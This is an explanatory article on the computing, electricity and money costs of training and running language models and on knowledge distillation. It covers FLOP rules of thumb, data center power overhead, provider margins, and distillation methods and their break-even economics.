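# Falling inference costs, distillation and the power limits on AI growth

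## What do AI training and use cost in computing and electricity?

The AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialized chips in data centers. These chips use electricity both to train a model and to run it. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes rapid falls in the money and energy it takes to train or run a model of a given ability.

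The largest AI data centers nevertheless now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power draw for a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes this growth to usage rising faster than the price of computing falls.

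The cost of one task, the electricity that all AI uses, and the power that a single training run needs are three different quantities. A company can cut the cost of an answer by 90% and still need a larger power connection the next year.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. It processes each token using its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In the simplest design, the model uses every parameter for each token. Many current models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters are divided into blocks called experts and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. Such a model might have a trillion parameters in total and use 100 billion of them for any one token. The number of parameters used, called active parameters, determines how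 much arithmetic a token takes. The chips still need enough memory for all the parameters, because every expert has to be ready for use.

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Two rules of thumb, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), cover most of what follows:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
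- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training runs the same forward calculation, then a backward one that works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about 4 operations per parameter, which brings the total to 6.

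Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An exchange of 500 tokens with that model, counting both question and answer, takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP, which matches the "100 trillion-odd" calculations that Ostrovsky gives for a chatbot's reply. Ostrovsky gives about 10²⁶ FLOP for training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), roughly eight times the training figure in this example.

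The 10²⁶ FLOP figure is a round number, and many strong models were trained with less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The forum user Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest Claude models may well have used more.

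Dividing one rule by the other shows that using a model takes more arithmetic than training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, whatever its size. For the example, that is 60 trillion tokens, or 120 billion exchanges. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so they would reach that total with about 120 short exchanges each. The rules also show why companies use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. A model with a tenth of the active parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for every token it processes.

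The rules are rough estimates that leave out the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. They also work poorly for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes long attempts at a problem and learns from a score, because much of the computation in that stage is inference.

### Power and energy

Power is a rate, measured in watts. Energy is that rate multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A site that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) for 100 days uses

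1 GW × 100 days × 24 hours = 2,400 gigawatt-hours (GWh),

or 2.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). For scale, Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites estimates from the International Energy Agency of 485 TWh for all the world's data centers in 2025, about 1.5% of global electricity, and 155 TWh for those that focus on AI. The hypothetical run would add about 1.5% to the AI figure. Training Grok 4, a large model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 0.31 TWh.

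Energy use determines a site's electricity bill and emissions, while power determines how large a grid connection or generator it needs. A company that doubles its chips to finish a run in half the time uses the same energy but needs twice the power. A company short of power can therefore still complete a run by letting it take longer, though commercial considerations determine how long it can wait.

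Mixing up the two units also makes compatible estimates seem to conflict. Spread over a year, 155 TWh is an average draw of about 18 GW, while Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at their rated power. The 18 GW figure is an average over a year in which the stock of chips was growing fast, and it covers only AI-focused sites.

### From the chip to the whole site

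The chips that do the arithmetic in a data center, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), use about 40% of its power at peak, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on the published specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. All the computing equipment together, including the switches that connect the servers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. Epoch AI calls this IT power. The whole facility, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses, draws about 1.4 times the IT power at its peak, or about 2.44 times as much as the GPUs.

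| Level | Draw at a facility using 1,000 MW |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 410 MW |
| Whole servers | 630 MW |
| All IT equipment | 710 MW |
| Total facility | 1,000 MW |

Announcements of a data center's size often don't specify whether the figure is its IT power or the total supply it needs. A data center with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.4 GW of supply in the worst case.

The estimate is least certain at the last step. Epoch AI's 1.4 averages two figures, 1.44 from a sample of data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. Cooling equipment can also differ in efficiency by a factor of two. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives GPUs a larger share, 50% to 60% of the energy at the biggest cloud companies' sites. Part of the gap may again come from the units, since cooling takes a larger share of a site's power at its peak than of its energy over a whole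 year.

To estimate the chip time a training run needs, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the run's FLOP by the chip's top speed and by its utilization, the fraction of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic. For the Nvidia H800, it assumes a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilization of 15% to 35%. At 25%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million GPU-hours, or 47,000 chips for 100 days. Nvidia rates such a chip at about 700 watts. Including Epoch AI's overhead, which comes from a newer system, raises that to 1.7 kilowatts, so the run uses about 190 GWh and draws 80 MW. Across the full utilization range, the draw is 60 to 130 MW. Newer chips would need less power.

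By the same method, a single answer that takes 10¹⁴ FLOP occupies one of these chips for about a second and uses roughly 0.5 watt-hours. This assumes 10% utilization, which is plausible because inference keeps chips less busy than training does. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. That estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

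### What the provider spends and what the customer pays

Denain and Wu assume that renting a GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour, the 10²⁶ run costs about $225 million. Each GPU and its share of the site use 1.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what industrial users in the United States pay, that electricity costs 14 cents, or about 7% of the $2 rent. The rest of the rent goes mainly to the GPUs, and also covers the building, the staff and the owner's profit.

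A cruder estimate from company totals gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW over the course of 2025. It puts planned computing spending for 2026 at $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. An average draw of 1.2 GW through 2025 is 10.5 TWh, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $840 million, or 5% of the budget. At the 15 to 20 cents that American households pay, the share would still be only 9% to 13%. Doubling the industrial price of electricity would therefore make AI computing roughly 5% to 7% more expensive. Ostrovsky reasonably infers that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, but the price of electricity is little guide to whether they can get it by the date they want it.

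The price customers pay can differ widely from the cost of computing. Companies usually charge developers per token, at a rate that reflects competition and strategy as well as cost, and over 90% of American AI users are on free chatbots, which still cost money to run. Using figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion with about $2.7 billion of inference computing, a gross margin of 40%. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it estimated to have gone to serving customers. That is under $3 billion for two quarters, while revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, so customers paid at least four times what the computing behind their answers cost.

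Costs also change for reasons other than efficiency. Anthropic's total computing bill, research included, rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in the third quarter of 2026. The company bought about half of that quarter's computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). R&D World reports that the consultancy Gartner expects providers' cost of running a trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but expects providers to keep much of the saving. Falling list prices are therefore decent evidence that costs have fallen, but they don't reliably show by how much.

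### Where the computing goes

By the arithmetic above, a gigawatt facility could host a dozen training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, but much of the computing at such sites goes to other work. AI developers divide their computing among the final training runs that produce released models, the experiments that precede those runs, and inference. Experiments here include running small-scale tests, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the developer never releases.

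In August 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between final training runs, experiments and inference. Later figures aren't a direct replacement for that estimate, because they cover single companies and mostly measure money or chips, but they suggest that final training runs take less than a third. In its September 2026 work on chip users, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, with a larger share for research in 2024. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over periods close to 2025. If OpenAI's ratio held in 2025, its final runs took about 5% of its total spending on computing. Their share of the calculations performed would be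 somewhat higher, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

Anthropic leaned further toward research in the first half of 2026, when most of its computing bill went to research and development. Our World in Data, by contrast, concludes that inference probably dominates the energy use of AI as a whole, because training Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of the electricity that AI used in 2025. That comparison is weak on its own, because it counts only one model's final training run and leaves out experiments and all other models. The conclusion could still be right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for the rest, but if it is used mostly to run finished models, inference would make up a larger share of the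 world's total than it does at the leading developers.

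## How does distillation work, and when does it pay?

A small language model is cheap to run, but ordinary training usually leaves it much less capable than a large one. Distillation narrows the gap by training the small model (the student) on the output of a more capable one (the teacher). The student doesn't receive the teacher's parameters and can have a completely different design.

Distillation predates chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted a single small network to replace groups of networks. Averaging a group's predictions gave accurate results but was too expensive to offer to many users. They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, and their loss function is still in use. Current methods differ in where the student's training text comes from and in how much of the teacher's output is used to train it.

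### From one right answer to a full set of probabilities

In ordinary training, a model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln q(correct token)

The loss is 0.51 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

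Distillation replaces the single correct token with the teacher's probabilities for all tokens. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the loss is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p(i) ln q(i)

This is at its lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Take a vocabulary of three words and the sentence "She poured the coffee into a", which continues with "cup" in the training text.

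| | cup | mug | shoe | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training gives the two students the same loss, even though student A predicts a fifth of the time that coffee is poured into a shoe. Under the distillation loss, their scores differ.

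The next training step also differs. Training changes each word's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. For student A, ordinary training has a target of 1 for "cup" and 0 for the rest, so it moves the scores by +0.40, −0.20 and −0.20, lowering "mug" as much as "shoe". Distillation moves them by +0.10, +0.09 and −0.19, so "mug" goes up. Student A would eventually learn about mugs from other sentences, but the teacher's second choice lets it learn from this one.

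Temperature controls how much the teacher's less likely choices count. A model turns its raw scores, z, into probabilities with the formula

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's three become 0.567, 0.365 and 0.068. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and goes back to 1 for actual use. Because a higher temperature shrinks the training updates by roughly T², the full loss multiplies them back up:

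loss = −T² Σ p(i) ln q(i), with p and q both computed at temperature T

Hinton and colleagues needed a higher temperature for recognizing handwritten digits, where the teacher was nearly always certain. It might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. Those probabilities carry information about what the image looks like, but they are too small to affect the loss. At a temperature of 20, the probability of a 3 rises to about half that of a 2, and the probability of a 7 to about a third.

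With that temperature, a small network made 74 errors on the standard test of 10,000 digits, compared with 146 after ordinary training and 67 for its larger teacher. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary run used none of the usual techniques against overfitting. In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single parameter, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

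Temperature seems to matter less for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best students were trained at a temperature of 1. This is probably because many words can plausibly come next in a sentence, so the teacher's probabilities are already spread out.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

Many developers can't see the teacher's probabilities, for instance because they only have access to a paid service that returns text. They can still have the teacher answer a set of prompts and train the student on the answers with the ordinary loss, even if the two models have different vocabularies. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train small models from the Qwen and Llama families on answers from its reasoning model R1 to about 800,000 prompts.

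The student loses less this way than one might expect, because the teacher's samples reflect its probabilities. If the teacher completes the coffee sentence 100 times, it writes "cup" about 70 times and "mug" about 29 times. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a model-training service, notes that training on such samples leads to the same objective as training on the full probabilities. Training on samples takes more text, but it lets developers discard the teacher's bad answers. For one of its own models, the chip company Nvidia had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve mathematics problems and kept only the solutions that another model judged correct, which left about 545,000 examples.

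The weakness of this approach is that the student trains only on situations the teacher got into. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake the teacher would never make. It then has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one, and after the first mistake it is continuing a text unlike anything it trained on. Long reasoning makes this worse because it gives the student more chances to go wrong.

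### Grading the student's own text

In on-policy distillation the student does the writing. A "policy" in reinforcement learning is a model's way of choosing its next token, and on-policy training uses text that the model itself produced. Agarwal and colleagues described the method for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In the version that Thinking Machines uses, each round goes as follows:

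1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, or part of an answer.
2. The teacher reads it once and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a grade, ln p − ln q.
4. Training makes tokens with good grades more likely and tokens with bad grades less likely.

When student A writes "shoe", the grade is ln(0.01/0.20), or −3.0. "Mug" gets +0.37 and "cup" +0.15. The teacher grades the text in a single pass, while the cheaper student does the slow work of writing it.

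The average grade over everything the student might write, with the sign flipped, is the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ q(i) ln(q(i)/p(i))

The reverse KL divergence measures how much more probability, on average, the student assigns to its own output than the teacher does. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and 0.43 for student A. The forward KL divergence, Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)), averages over the teacher's output instead. Reducing it is equivalent to reducing the distillation loss in the table above.

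The two directions favor different students. A student that always writes "cup" has a reverse KL of 0.36, which is better than student A's 0.43, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives no probability to "mug", which the teacher often writes. Reverse KL heavily penalizes writing things the teacher wouldn't but hardly penalizes leaving out some of the things it would, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also points out. That is often a sensible compromise for a small model that can't copy everything. Pairing reverse KL with the student's own text is only a custom, however. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) treats the choice of divergence and the choice of whose text to train on as separate, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depends on the task.

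In on-policy distillation, the teacher can only grade what the student writes, so grading can't make an approach more likely if the student never tries it. Developers therefore usually train the student on teacher-written text first, so that it at least attempts the right kinds of answers.

### Why a grade for every token teaches faster

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but it often provides only one score per attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 50 tokens or 5,000. On-policy distillation grades every token, so an attempt of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 grades. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a strong player rate every move.

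In one of its examples, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher gives the largest penalties to the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. It gives almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what the student had already written.

Alibaba's Qwen team measured the saving in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on teacher-written text, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems using either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it to 74.4%. At $2 per GPU-hour,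 distillation would cost about $3,600 and reinforcement learning about $36,000. Distillation also increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

The figure of a tenth covers only the student's last stage of training and leaves out the computing needed to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach the version from before that training. The student matched its teacher with 50 to 100 times less computing than the reinforcement learning had used. The two models were the same size, so the saving did not come from having a bigger teacher. Thinking Machines' explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for strategies that work, and copying a strategy takes much less computing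 than finding one. Producing the teacher still requires that search.

Thinking Machines also compared on-policy distillation with further training on teacher-written text. Raising a student's AIME score from 60% to 70% took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP with on-policy distillation. The company estimates that training on teacher-written text would have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4.9 × 10²¹ if the teacher had to write the text first. This 9-fold to 30-fold saving is less certain than Qwen's figure, because Thinking Machines extended a trend line to estimate the compute for training on teacher-written text instead of running that training.

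### What the scaling law predicts

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied whether distillation also beats ordinary training in the first and largest stage, when a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. Their controlled study was the largest on this question that they knew of. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, sometimes with a teacher smaller than the student.

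They measured the average next-token loss on text that the models hadn't seen. For ordinary training, this loss follows a known pattern:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. More parameters and more data both help, with diminishing returns. For a distilled student, Busbridge and colleagues found

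student loss = L + m × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

m = L^(−c₀) × [1 + (L/(d₁S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

where L is the teacher's loss, N and D describe the student, and S is the loss that the student would have reached through ordinary training. The constants are fitted anew. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used in the fit. The teacher's size and training data don't appear in it, because they affect the student only through L.

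The factor m describes how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher gets better. At first, improving the teacher lowers L by more than it raises the second term, so the student improves too. Past some point, the second term rises by more than L falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distilled two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 into 3-billion-parameter students. On a reading test called DROP, the 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 43.4 and the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 31.6, but the larger teacher's student scored only 18.9, while the smaller teacher's scored 22.5. In experiments with smaller models, the teacher that produced the best student was consistently about 2.5 times the student's size.

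Busbridge and colleagues regard that ratio as a special case. They argue that the outcome depends on how well the two models learn, and that size is a good proxy for this only when developers have trained all the teachers with a similar balance of parameters and data. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the problem may be milder with teacher-written text, which leaves out most of the detail in the teacher's probabilities. A large gap in size is therefore a reason to test several teachers, but it doesn't rule out distillation.

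Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training, according to Busbridge and colleagues, if both of these conditions hold:

- The student's training uses no more computing or tokens than a threshold, which rises with the student's size.
- The teacher already exists, or will have other uses besides training this one student.

With enough data or compute, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation, because it can find the best model of a given size, while a distilled student reaches that only if its teacher is exactly right. If the budget has to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training does better at every budget considered.

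The study's findings are compatible with Qwen's because it compares losses on web text, which only loosely track skill at mathematics or programming, and doesn't include reinforcement learning. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models as successes of distillation in this first stage, but cite one report of distillation making models worse.

### The break-even point

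The second condition can be put into numbers with the rules of thumb for counting FLOP. The total computing for a distilled student has three parts:

- training the student: 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- computing the teacher's probabilities: 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- training the teacher: 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) provides realistic model sizes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, using about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek gave Flash its own full training on text, so the following example, in which a company distills a Pro-sized teacher into a Flash-sized student, is hypothetical.

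Suppose distillation lets the student reach the same quality with a quarter of the tokens, 8 trillion. Training the student then takes 0.62 × 10²⁴ FLOP and computing the teacher's probabilities takes 0.78 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁴, which is 1.1 × 10²⁴ less than ordinary training. Training the teacher took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company needs nine such students to save that much compute. If it computes the teacher's probabilities once and stores them for all the students, six are enough. If distillation cuts the tokens only to a third, the company needs 16 students without storing the probabilities.

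Distillation may not save compute even when the teacher has already been trained. With these two sizes, computing the teacher's probabilities uses more compute than the student saves unless distillation reduces the student's training tokens by a factor of at least 2.3. The general threshold is 1 + teacher parameters/(3 × student parameters). It rises with the teacher's size, which gives companies a reason besides the capacity gap to avoid very large teachers.

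A company can also spread the computing over queries. The next table shows the total computing per token processed for customers, in billions of FLOP. It assumes a single student, distilled with 8 trillion tokens, that is good enough to replace the teacher.

| Tokens processed | Running the student | Distilling it | Training the teacher | Total | Total if customers use the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
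| 10 trillion | 26 | 141 | 970 | 1,137 | 1,068 |
| 100 trillion | 26 | 14 | 97 | 137 | 195 |
| 1,000 trillion | 26 | 1 | 10 | 37 | 108 |

Distilling the student pays for itself after about 20 trillion tokens. That is 40 billion exchanges of 500 tokens, or 40 per user for a service with a billion users. But even at 100 trillion tokens, training the teacher makes up 71% of the total cost, so the student's running cost of 26 is close to the full cost only at a very large volume.

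The table understates the teacher's share because it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind a released model, as well as the experiments, which can use far more compute than the final training run. Counting in FLOP slightly overstates the share, because chips compute the probabilities for existing text more efficiently than they write new text.

A company can distill from a teacher model that another company paid to train. Nvidia, for example, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions without bearing the cost of training that model. This lets a company make a good small model for a fraction of the full cost. The industry as a whole still bears the teacher's cost, since these cheap models depend on someone carrying out a large training run and finding the power for it.

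### Merging specialists of the same size

Much of the distillation that AI companies describe in 2026 is meant to combine skills in one model rather than to make a smaller one. Hugging Face's July overview, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), reports that the teachers in these projects are usually the same size as the student. Reinforcement learning on one skill tends to erode others, so the companies copy a model several times, train each copy in one field such as programming or web search, and then use on-policy distillation to combine the specialists in a single model.

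DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialist models into V4, replacing a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Nvidia, 2026) give scores from before and after distillation.

| Model | Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
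| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The merged model often matches its specialists and sometimes beats them. It has as many active parameters as before, so each token takes the same amount of computing, and training the specialists raises the training cost. A report that a company "uses distillation" is therefore not evidence that its model has become cheaper to run.

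The student stayed furthest behind on web research and Humanity's Last Exam. In both cases the specialist had learned at least partly by imitating new examples, whereas reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. Nvidia gives this explanation for Humanity's Last Exam, where the specialist had trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that was new to the student. The student rarely produced that kind of reasoning, so the specialist had little of it to grade.

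A short warm-up on the specialists' training data helped in some fields. It raised the merged model's score on BrowseComp from 33.0 to 44.4, but on Humanity's Last Exam only from 26.3 to 26.7. For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia branched the specialists from the same saved version that became the student, and found that some scores peaked within a few training steps and then declined.

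DeepSeek compares the student's and the specialist's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position, because grading only the tokens the student wrote made its training unstable. But Nvidia tried the same comparison in preliminary experiments and got consistently worse results on some tasks.

Merging specialists may not need on-policy distillation. An alternative is to average their parameters, which takes almost no computing. DeepSeek considers distillation better because averaging often degrades performance. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that combining the parameters closed 67% of the gap to the specialists before any distillation. It also cites one study in which combining parameters recovered most of the gains from on-policy distillation, and another in which a plain average of text specialists closed less than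 half of the gap.

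## How much cheaper are distilled models, and what do they lose?

DeepSeek distilled six small models from R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. The case is well documented because *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) lists the sizes and scores of R1 and the small models side by side. DeepSeek trained the small models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. It did not then apply reinforcement learning, though it expected that doing so would have improved them substantially.

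R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, while the distilled models use all of theirs. In the table, AIME is the 2024 mathematics competition, MATH consists of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt.

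| Model | Active parameters | Computing per token, relative to R1 | Parameters to store, relative to R1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 100% | 100% | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 189% | 10% | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 86% | 5% | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 38% | 2% | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
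| Llama student | 8 billion | 22% | 1% | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 19% | 1% | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 4% | 0.2% | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student uses only 14% less arithmetic per token than its teacher, R1, and the 70-billion-parameter student uses nearly twice as much as R1. The students mainly save memory. At one byte per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1 needs at least nine such GPUs. This matters a great deal to someone running a model on their own equipment, but less to a large provider, which can spread R1 over many GPUs and keep them all busy.

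The 7-billion-parameter student uses about a fifth of R1's computing per token. It scores 4.5 points lower than R1 on MATH, but 22 lower on GPQA and 24 lower on AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter student uses about a twenty-fifth of R1's computing per token and scores 13, 38 and 51 points lower on the same tests.

The losses look smaller on MATH than they are, because R1's score is close to perfect. R1 gets 2.7% of the problems wrong and the 7-billion-parameter student gets 7.2% wrong, nearly three times as many. On GPQA, which offers four choices per question, random guessing would score 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above that, the 7-billion student 24 points and the 1.5-billion student only 9.

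Repeated attempts can make up some of the loss, but the extra computation cancels the savings. When the 7-billion-parameter student answers each AIME problem 64 times and submits its most common answer, its score rises to 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. If the answers are equally long, those 64 attempts take 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter student reaches only 52.7% this way and, on the same assumption, takes 2.6 times as much arithmetic as one R1 attempt.

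### What the teacher added

A student's score also depends on the model it started from. DeepSeek isolated the teacher's contribution by training the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled version scored 72.6%, 94.3% and 62.1%.

Far fewer than 800,000 examples can be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports training the same base model on only 920 answers from R1, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. The student did better than the leading models trained by reinforcement learning alone, both on newer mathematics contests and on GPQA. Old mathematics problems contain hardly any of the biology or chemistry that GPQA tests, so the student probably learned a way of working through problems and applied it to facts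 the base model already had.

This kind of distillation also takes little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, generating them with R1 took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter student on them for one pass takes 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That total, which excludes the original training of both models, is less than 1/8,000 of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training R1.

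Comparisons with other companies' models need more care. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in 2024, by 28.9% to 9.3% on AIME and by 83.9% to 74.6% on MATH, but lost by 33.8% to 49.9% on GPQA and by 16.9% to 32.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GPT-4o also answered without long reasoning. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens in total. A student that reasons at R1's length must therefore cost about one-twelfth as much per token as GPT-4o to cost the same per answer.

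### How the best models shrank after GPT-4

Distillation probably also helped shrink the flagship models that companies sold in 2024. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. On that trend, models with close to 10 trillion parameters would have appeared by the end of 2024. But Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

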